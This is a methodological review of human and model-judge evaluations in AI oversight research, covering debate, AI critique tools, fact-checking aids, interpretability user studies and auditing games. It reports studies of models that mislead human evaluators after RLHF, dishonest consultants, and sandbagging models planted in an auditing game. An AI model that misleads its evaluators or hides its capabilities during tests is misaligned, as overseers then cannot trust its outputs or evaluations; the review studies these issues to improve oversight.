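The swap test shows that models still favour certain positions. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave a verdict with over 98% confidence and reversed it when the answers were swapped. Model judges also favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse, and sometimes treated quotations as genuine when the software had marked them as unverified. Khan and colleagues dealt with the position and length biases by judging with the answers in both orders and limiting the number of words.

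Using models as judges can also weaken information blinding. Michael and colleagues point out that the QuALITY stories come from public-domain texts that are probably in the models' training data. A model judge might therefore answer from memory and ignore the debate. The risk is greater with COVID-19 claims, which are widely discussed online. Researchers can check for this by asking the model each question without a transcript, as Khan and colleagues did. Their model judges got 48% right, which is close to chance.

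Researcher allegiance is at least as much of a problem with model judges as with human ones, and may be a bigger one because trying another prompt is so easy. Khan and colleagues found that debate worked better when the same model picked the most persuasive draft and judged the debate, so they used one model for both to maximise accuracy in debate. They disclosed this choice and found that stronger debaters also led to higher accuracy with two other model judges. But a team with no stake in debate might have used a different model to pick the drafts.

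Model judges may also exaggerate how much debate helps people. Two of the studies tested both kinds of judge:

| Study | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 60.0% | 70.1% | 10.1 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 70.7% | 19.0 points |

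In both studies, the model's difference was about twice as large as the human one, though Qwen2.5-7B had the largest difference of the five types of judge in Rahman and colleagues' study. The models were especially bad at resisting a dishonest consultant. In Carro and colleagues' study, the discrepancy was reversed, and some AI judges lost accuracy. A team therefore can't rely on model judges to determine even whether debate helps or harms human judges.

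## Experiments with AI critiques and assistants

Most AI help for people checking AI output is simpler than a debate between two advisers. It gives them a list of possible flaws, a page of search results or a chatbot to question. Researchers usually test it by comparing people who have the help with people who don't, and this comparison is the most exposed to bias from expectations and extra time. A trial of debate against consultancy gives judges in both groups an AI system's arguments, but here only one group gets any help. People in that group know they have a new tool, and in the AI placebo studies a sham tool was enough to raise people's expectations. They also have more to read, and someone who spends eight minutes on a document instead of five may find more errors even if the tool's comments are worthless.

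### Nine kinds of help with fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) partly separated these effects. People recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker built by Google DeepMind had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people without help. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Its accuracy on these was only 60.5%, which left room for people to improve on it.

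The study split the raters into ten groups of about 72. One had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work.

| Help shown | Accuracy | p-value against no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | 0.61 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 0.02 |
| Two AI write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | 0.37 |

The other six kinds of help included the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, and none was significantly better than no help. People who saw the reasoning and the verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

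Several biases can't explain these results. Each rater worked in only one group, so no habits carried over between conditions, and the groups ran at the same time. The answer key came from a different pool of trained raters. But Jain and colleagues don't say whether they assigned raters to groups at random. They also counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so help that only made raters more willing to guess would have raised their measured accuracy.

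The raters knew that the help came from an AI. It appeared in a blue box headed "Experimental AI-generated Factcheck", with a warning that it could be misleading. But every assisted group saw that heading, which makes the search-results group a rough stand-in for a placebo group. Those raters had the same box and the same warning, and they spent longer on each sentence than any other group. We can use them to split the benefit of the quotations:

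73.3 − 67.3 = (73.3 − 68.7) + (68.7 − 67.3)

By this estimate, 4.6 of the 6 points come from the quotations and 1.4 from everything else, including expectations, extra time and any use of the search results. But the 4.6-point gap isn't significant (p > 0.11). If that is the true size of the effect, a new study would need roughly three times as many raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The p-value of 0.02 is also weaker evidence than it would be on its own, because it is the lowest of nine. If no kind of help had any effect, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result that extreme about 19% of the time.

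Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. The bonus slowed raters down, but the accuracy of those working without help rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which wasn't significant. Extra time and effort therefore don't seem to improve accuracy much on this task. When both groups were offered the bonus, the advantage of the quotations shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

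### When practice replaces the tool

The same team later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters without help now scored 74.1%, slightly more than raters with the quotations had scored earlier. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full AI write-up, with its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

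Jain and colleagues tested a system that accepts the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and otherwise takes a majority vote of people. In their headline result, the system was right 91.3% of the time when people had quotations and 89.3% when they had no help (p = 0.001). But the 89.3% comes from the first round of the study, while the 91.3% comes from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. In the final round, when both groups had practice, the figures were 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% with no help. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher score.

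In the final round, people could take part in more than one condition, so habits could carry over, and the raters who kept coming back may have been better than those who left. Even so, the results suggest that a tool can look useful mainly because its users are new to the task.

Bowman, Hyun et al. (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, also left the order unbalanced, but put the assisted questions first. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote most of the debate studies above, led this one at Anthropic. Five people answered specialist exam questions, and another five answered questions about long stories from QuALITY, with five minutes per question. Everyone answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then a different random 100 without it. Average accuracy on the exam questions was 75.4% with help and 57.2% without it. On the story questions, it was 76.8%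 with help and 48.6% without it.

Bowman and colleagues point out that learning would favour the second, unassisted set, so this order should understate any benefit from assistance. But participants could also do worse on the second set because they were bored or had lost a tool they had got used to. Practice seems to have had little effect, as participants improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

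The choice of participants matters more. These averages cover four people per task, because the researchers dropped the person with by far the highest score without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). They did this because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model, but it also lowers the baseline. If the two excluded people gained nothing from the chatbot, including them would cut the average improvements from about 18 and 28 points to about 15 and 23.

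The researchers also revealed what they hoped for in the instructions for the assisted questions. They warned that the chatbot alone would get fewer than three-quarters of the answers right, and added, "We're interested in whether you can get 80 or 90% of them right." Anthropic hired the participants through Surge AI, a data-labelling company with three staff among the paper's authors, and the participants sent pages of comments on the work. They could easily have wanted the chatbot to succeed. Even so, accuracy against an answer key is hard to inflate, and the five-minute limit on the stories applied with and without help. The exam questions had no time limit, so extra time could explain some of the improvement on them.

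### When the tool fills in the answer

Many critique studies count the flaws that people report, rather than asking multiple-choice questions with one right answer. If the AI tool writes the report, a person who accepts everything it suggests will get a high score without checking anything.

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, OpenAI's contractors wrote as many criticisms as they could of a summary of a long passage. With assistance, they saw up to eight model-written criticisms and could click a button to use any of them. They reported about 50% more flaws with this help, but most of their criticisms came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those.

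Saunders and colleagues dealt with this problem by including summaries that contractors had deliberately made misleading. Each summary's writer recorded its hidden flaw and later checked whether other people had found it. Those people found the flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without. If the two figures are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 32 percentage points. The summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so contractors were not just accepting bad criticisms. There is little evidence that the help led to more criticisms that were both valid and new to the summary's writer (0.24 per summary against 0.18, a difference smaller than its standard error).

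The writers came from the same pool of contractors, and Saunders and colleagues don't say whether the writers knew which reviewers had help. Each summary went to a different contractor in each condition, but the paper doesn't report whether the assignment was random, how many contractors took part, or in what order they did assisted and unassisted work. The model's criticisms came with scores predicting how helpful each would be, which builds a label effect into the tool.

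Extra time probably doesn't explain the result. In an earlier test, contractors reported an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four criticisms and 1.31 with eight, but they took about as long with eight criticisms (6.26 minutes) as without help (6.27 minutes). Contractors in both assisted groups knew they had help, so expectation alone doesn't easily explain why they reported more flaws with eight criticisms than with four. However, eight criticisms also gave them more buttons to click, and this test didn't check for hidden flaws.

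McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, went further in pre-filling reviewers' answers. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in code. OpenAI's contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, reviewed code written by ChatGPT and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When they had CriticGPT's help, its comments were already in the answer box for them to keep, edit or delete.

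Other contractors then rated four reviews of the same code side by side. On bugs that people had caught before, they preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own reviews to the unassisted ones 62.8% of the time. A contractor who submitted the pre-filled comments unread would therefore have done about as well by this measure. But the contractors did improve accuracy, since the assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's.

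The raters never knew who had written a review, and in the evaluation nobody rated their own. The second precaution was worthwhile, because contractors who rated their own bug descriptions while producing training data typically gave them higher scores than independent raters did. The blinding may have been imperfect, though, because CriticGPT wrote longer critiques. In training data that included both kinds, the model's critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the human ones 126. McAleese and colleagues don't report testing whether raters could guess the source. They also don't report the number of contractors, whether help was assigned at random, or whether the order of assisted and unassisted reviews was balanced.

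In another experiment from the paper, OpenAI had CriticGPT look for problems in answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find one, a second contractor read the critique and agreed that there was a serious problem 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison isn't a direct test of assistance, because the answers CriticGPT flagged may well have contained more mistakes than "flawless" answers in general. The team could have measured the benefit of reading a critique by having half of the flagged answers reviewed without one.

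McAleese and colleagues measured accuracy directly by giving contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed a set of tests. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve accuracy. This may be due more to the critic than to the contractors, since the critiques came from an early version that lacked the later search method and often missed the bugs.

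Saunders and colleagues had a similar experience when they first tried to measure whether critiques helped people choose the better of two answers. Critiques written by people helped significantly, but the improvement from the model's critiques was within the noise. They dropped this task because it needed too much labelling, and counted flaws instead. Both teams reported these failures, but their better-known results come from outcomes on which a tool can score well without improving anyone's judgement.

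A shared critique can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove little, but the authors worry that such critiques could anchor people's judgements. If they do, a majority vote won't remove the error, because every rater has the same anchor.

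### Comparing two assistants blind

Participants always know whether they have help, but a study can hide which version they are using. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used this kind of blinding to test whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. They hired 35 freelancers through Upwork to check answers about QuALITY stories, and ten students to check computer programs. For the stories, the model gave an answer and argued for it, much as a consultant would.

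The evaluators weren't told whether an output came from the model before or after this training. They had the same time limit for both (three minutes for a story and ten for a program), and nobody saw the same question twice. The training barely changed how often the model was right. But on questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the trained model's answers about stories, up from 41.0% before training. For programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18.3 points. Neither expectations about AI help nor extra time can explain these differences. The method section doesn't describe how the researchers divided the two models' outputs among the evaluators, so differences between evaluators are harder to rule out.

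OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings, and contractors from the same pool then judged its critiques. A critic trained this way could learn to write critiques that those contractors like, whether or not the critiques are correct. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by inserting known bugs and telling raters what they were. The preference scores are still weaker evidence than the number of known bugs caught.

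The four comparisons of assisted and unassisted work differ mostly in who took part and how the researchers scored the results:

| Study | Random assignment to help | Did people know the help was from an AI? | Order of assisted and unassisted work | Scoring | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, main round | Separate groups, randomness not reported | Yes | Not applicable | Answer key | Online workers |
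| Saunders and colleagues | Not reported | Description not reported | Not reported | Writers of the misleading summaries, blinding not reported | Developer's contractors |
| McAleese and colleagues | Not reported | Description not reported | Not reported | Other contractors, blind to source | Developer's contractors |
| Bowman and colleagues | No, everyone did both | Yes | Help always first | Answer key | Contractors hired through another company |

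The models in these studies are much weaker than current ones, so the sizes of the benefits measured are mostly of historical interest. A better critic would probably help more, but people would also trust it more easily when it is wrong.

### A placebo critique

None of these studies gave people a placebo critique. The nearest equivalent is a side experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which a model picked quotations from the passage to support each criticism. Highlighting these quotations saved contractors a little under a minute. The researchers then highlighted the longest strings of words shared by the criticism and the passage instead. This simple text matching saved almost as much time, so the benefit came mostly from having something highlighted, not from the model's choice of quotations.

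A fair placebo for a code critique would match the real one in number of comments, style and length, so that it takes as long to read. The comments would concern randomly chosen lines and be true but unhelpful, such as "This line assumes the file contains plain text, so check that it does." False comments would be unfair, because they could mislead reviewers. Comments copied from a critique of a different program would be easier to produce, but reviewers would soon notice that they didn't fit.

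Some placebo comments will land on the bug by chance. If one line of a 40-line program is faulty, comments on four randomly chosen lines will include the faulty one 10% of the time. Leaving these hits in makes the placebo a fair comparison for the real critique, because its comments are then placed without knowledge of where the bug is. Removing them would mean that the placebo always steered reviewers away from the bug.

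The researchers could tell both groups that they will see "automated comments, which may or may not be useful". This is true of both sets of comments, so the researchers don't have to lie. A third group would get no comments but would have to spend as long on each program as the others. If the placebo group finds more bugs than the third group, something other than time is helping, such as expectation or a reason to reread particular lines.

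Such a study should count planted bugs found or correct verdicts rather than the total number of flaws reported, because people who can accept a comment with one click may accept useless ones too. Separately recording how many placebo comments they accept would show how much of an apparent improvement could come from accepting comments indiscriminately.

Cost is one likely obstacle, because 200 placebo reviews at 50 minutes each would take about 167 hours of skilled work with a tool that the researchers know to be useless. Giving the placebo to a random fifth of the reviewers would be cheaper and would at least show whether most of the benefit disappears.

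## Human studies of interpretability methods

Two studies of interpretability methods used a placebo, which none of the critique studies did. Researchers have tested these methods by asking people to use explanations to predict what a model will do or to judge it, to rate whether patterns in a network's internal activity make sense, or to find a planted flaw.

### Random explanations of Airbnb prices

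Many explanations use *feature attribution*, which scores each part of a model's input by how much it influenced the output. For a model that predicts the price of a holiday flat, a bar chart might show a long bar for the number of bedrooms and a short one for the number of reviews.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed feature attribution charts to 796 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person made ten comparisons between two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and picked the one they expected to be more accurate. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

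Each person saw bars from only one of four sources. Two were ridge and lasso, simple statistical models whose own weights serve as the explanation. The third was SHAP, a method for explaining more complex models, and the fourth was random numbers, used as a placebo. All the charts had the same design, so nobody could tell the source by looking. The researchers also randomised the order of the comparisons and the order of the two models within each one.

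Some people saw models that used 19 facts about each listing, and the others saw models that used eight more. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Source of the bars | 19 facts | Lead over placebo | 27 facts | Lead over placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | – | 60.2% | – |
| Ridge | 55.1% | +5.6 | 46.7% | −13.5 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | +4.6 | 54.3% | −5.9 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | +3.1 | 69.5% | +9.3 |

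Without the placebo, readers would naturally compare the results with the 50% expected from guessing, and Lasso would seem to help slightly in both versions. Compared with the placebo, Lasso helps in one version and does harm in the other. SHAP still looks useful with 27 facts, but its advantage falls from 19.5 points over guessing to 9.3 over the placebo.

Random numbers contain no information about the models, so a score of 60.2% needs explaining. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with no other useful information picked the model with the lower error shown on the screen, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 facts and six of the ten with 27, very close to the placebo groups' scores. If so, the scores reflect a clue on the page rather than people's expectations. The researchers call this explanation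 speculative, but the correction works either way because every group saw the same clue.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the charts was better than no chart. It also used only ten listings. Some were much harder than others, and these differences were larger than most of the effects the researchers were looking for, so ten other listings might have produced different results.

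### Heatmaps with a placebo and a group without help

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a larger study with both comparison groups, recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk to test whether explanations helped them learn to predict an image classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. While studying, most groups also saw heatmaps marking the parts of each picture that had influenced the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so the maps couldn't reveal the classifier's answers.

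The placebo was a map of the picture's most eye-catching parts, calculated without using the classifier. Colin and colleagues included it in case having any map made people pay more attention. Each person saw one kind of map or none. The researchers chose this design because an earlier study had shown people the same images first without explanations and then with them, so the effect of practice could have been mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

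There were three tasks, each with about 30 people per group. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families. In the third, it often confused two species of fox, and people had to predict when. These are average accuracies over the three rounds:

| Task | No map | Placebo map | Best of six real methods |
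|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

For the huskies and wolves, the placebo result strengthens the case for heatmaps. People with the placebo map did no better than people without a map, so extra attention can't explain the 21-point gain. For the leaves, extra attention explains at most a small part of the gain.

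The fox results show why a study needs both a placebo group and a group with no map. People given the best real maps scored 3.9 points higher than those given the placebo, but people without a map did just as well. A team that had compared the real maps only with the placebo might have reported a small benefit. If the placebo really lowered accuracy, it may have done so by drawing attention to parts of the picture that the classifier ignored, much as a sham critique can waste a reviewer's time.

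Colin and colleagues' data only weakly support their suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The placebo groups did 3.0 and 3.8 points worse than the groups without maps on two tasks, and slightly better on the third. Each group gave roughly 630 test answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 2.7 points.

The analysis covers only 723 of the 1,150 participants because the researchers filtered out people who seemed uncooperative. Excluding them is safe if the filter removes similar people from every group. But if a confusing map makes people give up, the filter may remove the people the map failed to help.

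### Believing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw an AI system's identification of a bird with an explanation, and said whether they thought the identification was right. The researchers hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on their own knowledge of birds. The studies covered four explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs.

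| Method | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers whichever explanation method they saw. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. However, the study had neither a placebo nor a group without explanations. Perhaps people would accept about 60% of an AI system's answers with any explanation, or with none. Giving some participants a heatmap made for a different photograph would help separate trust in the explanation's content from a general habit of agreeing.

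The researchers compared their results with chance because people without explanations would have had no relevant information. This is a good reason when measuring accuracy, since such people could only guess, but a poor one when measuring belief, because nobody knows in advance how often people believe an answer they can't check.

The evidence on accuracy is therefore stronger. In a second task, people saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. With GradCAM heatmaps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's own answer was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%, so the heatmaps were little or no help when the model was wrong, which is when a person most needs to overrule it.

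At the end of the study, participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. By then they had seen their own scores, and their ratings of how well they understood the method had dropped slightly.

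Like other ratings, these preferences are easier to bias than accuracy scores. The question was what would convince participants to use the model without explanations. This wording treats the model with explanations as the default. Asking half the participants the reverse question would have shown how much the wording mattered.

### Rating what a network has learned

In other studies, researchers ask people about the inside of a network instead of its answers. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few *features* chosen from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea, such as text in Arabic script.

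Researchers show a rater the passages of text in which a feature is most active and ask whether the passages have anything in common. Answering takes a lot of judgement, because a rater can find some pattern in almost any set of passages.

In a 2023 Anthropic paper, one author, who had helped write the scoring rules, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater also scored passages with weaker activity, because the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look more interpretable than it is. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

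Later studies compared methods of finding features, where the differences are much smaller. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested a new design from Google DeepMind against the standard one. Raters saw features in random order, without knowing which design each came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, and compared ratings by the same person for the same part of the same model. A generous rater would therefore raise both designs' scores without favouring either.

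The new design scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060 from a one-sided test, which can only detect an advantage for the new design. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. The researchers reported that they couldn't tell which design was more interpretable. The advantage was much larger in one of the three parts of the network they examined (0.40, p = 0.003), but the other two showed no clear difference.

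In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure to compare three autoencoder designs, including a new one, JumpReLU. Five people each rated one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, and the ratings were similar for all three designs. With 135 ratings per design, though, the 95% interval for a difference in the share of "yes" answers could extend about 12 percentage points either way, so smaller differences could easily go unnoticed.

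*Transcoders* resemble sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what part of a network does to its input instead of reconstructing the network's activity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) themselves rated 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder. They shuffled the features and didn't check which method each came from until they had rated all 100.

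| Study | Raters | Features rated | Method hidden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues | 5 for one model and 7 for another, described as experts | 342 | Yes | Slight lead for the new design, not significant |
| Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues | 5, not identified in the procedure | 405 | Yes | Similar for all three designs |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | The authors | 100 | Yes | 41 of 50 interpretable for the transcoder, 38 of 50 for the autoencoder |

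The two Google DeepMind papers don't specify in their descriptions of the rating procedure whether any raters were authors. The earlier paper's acknowledgements thank Nicholas Sonnerat for help with labelling features, and Sonnerat also contributed to the later paper. This suggests that people connected to the research team did at least some of the labelling.

### A blinded author is still an author

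Hiding the method stops raters from favouring one side in doubtful cases. In the study by Dunefsky and colleagues, each method had eight features rated "maybe". Upgrading half of these for each method would have raised the counts from 41 and 38 to 45 and 42, leaving the lead at three features.

Even when blinded to the method, an author who hopes that features in general will make sense can rate both methods' features too generously. The comparison between the methods remains fair, but the figure of about 80% interpretable features may be too high, and an outside rater might accept far fewer.

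Authors also decide what counts as interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues noted that 16 of the autoencoder's interpretable features, but only six of the transcoder's, seemed to respond to a single word or part of a word regardless of context. Excluding these features widens the transcoder's lead from 41–38 to 35–22. The team kept the comparison less favorable to the transcoder as its main result. But another team could decide whether to exclude such features after learning which model each came from, and hiding the labels during rating wouldn't prevent this.

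Blinding also does not ensure that the methods being rated are equally well tuned. In a separate, computer-scored comparison in the same paper, the researchers tuned the learning rate, which controls how quickly a network learns, on transcoders and then used the same rate for autoencoders. They acknowledged that it might not be the best rate for autoencoders.

Finally, an author who rates items blind may still recognise which method produced them. Someone who has spent months looking at features and neurons will know that neurons usually respond to a mix of unrelated things. In the 2023 Anthropic study, the gap in scores was so wide that the rater could probably have guessed the source of many items. Blinding therefore gave less protection there than in a comparison of two similar autoencoders. This doesn't make the finding false, because a real difference between methods often makes them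 easy to tell apart.

Outside raters would solve some of these problems, but they may not recognise a pattern in computer code or a foreign language, and might mark a clear feature as meaningless. A practical compromise is to have authors and outsiders rate some of the same features. If the outsiders accept fewer features but find the same difference between methods, the comparison is sound even though the number of meaningful features is in doubt.

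Researchers can also hide the answer from themselves. In what they call "blind case studies", Dunefsky and colleagues worked out what a feature responded to from its connections to other features, without reading any of the passages that activated it. In one case, they predicted that a feature responded to semicolons between citations in brackets, and the passages confirmed this. If they had read the passages first, they might have noticed only the connections that fitted. Information blinding protects against bias here because it hides the answer from the researcher interpreting the feature.

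### Letting a model do the rating

People can rate only a tiny fraction of a network's features. In *Jumping Ahead*, human raters covered 405 features, while Google's Gemini Flash model scored 1,000 from each of 154 autoencoders. Gemini first read passages marked with numbers showing how active a feature was, and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict those numbers without seeing them again. A feature scored higher when the predictions were closer to the actual numbers.

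This test also had a kind of placebo, an autoencoder with random settings that had learned nothing. Its features scored much worse than real ones, but their average was still clearly above zero, so a positive score alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned anything. The human raters had no such comparison, so it's hard to know how many meaningless features they would have accepted. Mixing some random features into their list would have been an easy way to find out.

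The 2023 Anthropic team similarly applied its method to a language model whose weights it had shuffled. Many of the resulting features still responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature". A rater who saw only the passages that activated such a feature could reasonably call it interpretable, even though the shuffled model had lost what it learned in training.

Automatic scores can also fail to measure whether an explanation helps people. Colin and colleagues found that a standard measure of how faithfully a heatmap reflects a classifier poorly predicted whether the heatmap helped people. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between people's confidence in an answer and three automatic measures of how well a heatmap picked out the object. A model that reads explanations may be a better substitute for people than these measures, but researchers would still have to test that against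 human results.

### Searching for a planted flaw

A rating measures whether an explanation makes sense to someone, not whether it helps them discover anything. *Auditing games* test more directly whether explanations help people discover things. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what the first team did. Because the first team knows the flaw, the second team's answer can be checked against it instead of being judged on whether it sounds right.

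Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, that was inspired by an earlier one by Marks and colleagues (2025). Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. The others were harmless but could have odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

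The harmless models were an important control because a team that calls every model dangerous will never miss a dangerous one. Taylor and colleagues write that their red team, unlike the one in the earlier game, could design harmless models specifically to cause false alarms. A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's evidence. The teams first played a practice game, partly to check that no information was leaking between them.

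In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models, and it classified two correctly.

Both scores provide little evidence about the tools. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or fewer right 19% of the time. The improvement could have come from the new tools, or from the same people looking at the same models again after 160 hours of practice. The debate studies had the same fixed-order problem, though here the researchers at least withheld the first results until the second phase was over.

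After the game, both teams worked together on other methods, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues caution that this isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those methods. Once investigators know which models are guilty, they can keep adjusting a method until it points to the right ones. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game, are too few to estimate how often any method works.

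Adding a few more teams helps less than one might expect. Suppose four teams look for a flaw, two of them chosen at random to use an interpretability tool, and only those two succeed. If the tool made no difference and two teams were going to succeed anyway, the chance that they would be the two with the tool is

1 / (number of ways to choose 2 teams from 4) = 1/6, or about 17%

So even a perfect result with four teams is weak evidence. With six teams, three of them with the tool, the chance of a perfect split by luck falls to 1 in 20. Real results will rarely split perfectly, because a skilled team may succeed without the tool and an unlucky one may fail with it. If the tool raised a team's chance of success from 40% to 80%, a study would need more than 20 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At 160 hours per team, the study would take over 6,400 hours of skilled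 work.

An auditing game has an advantage over a typical test of a new technique because its two teams have opposing allegiances. The red team wants the tools to fail, and the blue team wants them to succeed. Few debate or critique studies give anyone a reason to make the technique look bad.

### Tools that describe activity in words

AI investigators can take part in far more games than people can, and researchers have already used them to test a new kind of tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to describe the activity and the other to reconstruct it from the description alone. In an automated test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the tool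 did better than those without it.

Like the model judges in debate studies, these agents can start each run with no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can test the same agent with and without the tool. But a thousand runs of one model share the same strengths and blind spots, so they are not equivalent to a thousand different investigators. Researchers also can't tell from the result how a person would use the tool.

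The difference matters more for text than for earlier kinds of output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, points out that the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Anyone can read a sentence, so researchers no longer need specialists as raters. But a fluent sentence can be convincing and false. If people believe more than half of the wrong answers that come with a heatmap, they may well believe a false statement about what a model is "thinking".

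Researchers can check such statements by planting a secret in a model. Anthropic tested another tool, the Activation Oracle, which answers questions about a model's activity, on a model trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Researchers could then compare the tool's answers with the actual word. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed tests of whether a tool can reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint misled a model, or catch a model making something up without admitting it. Every score improved early in the tool's training, but further training sometimes lowered scores on these auditing tests. Bazzani and Mossing also found ways to reduce the number of false claims in the tool's descriptions.

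These tools would be unusually easy to test on people with a placebo. For the placebo, the tool could describe the model's activity on a different prompt, giving investigators text in the same style without the relevant information.

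## How often the controls are used and reported

The closest evidence on how often researchers use these controls comes from audits of language generation, explainable AI and human-computer interaction. None of these audits counted controls in studies of debate or critiques. In language generation, where people rate text written by software, two audits found that 12.5% and 14% of papers described some protection against order effects. Neither gives a rate for blinding or rater independence, so those rates are even less certain.

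### Two counts of order controls

*Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Only 12.5% of the papers with a human evaluation gave details of the study design, such as item order, randomisation, counterbalancing, or whether raters scored different qualities of a text together or separately. Other counts in the review imply that about 50 of the 89 papers included a human evaluation, so 12.5% is about six papers. If we treat the 50 as a sample of the wider field, the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 24%.

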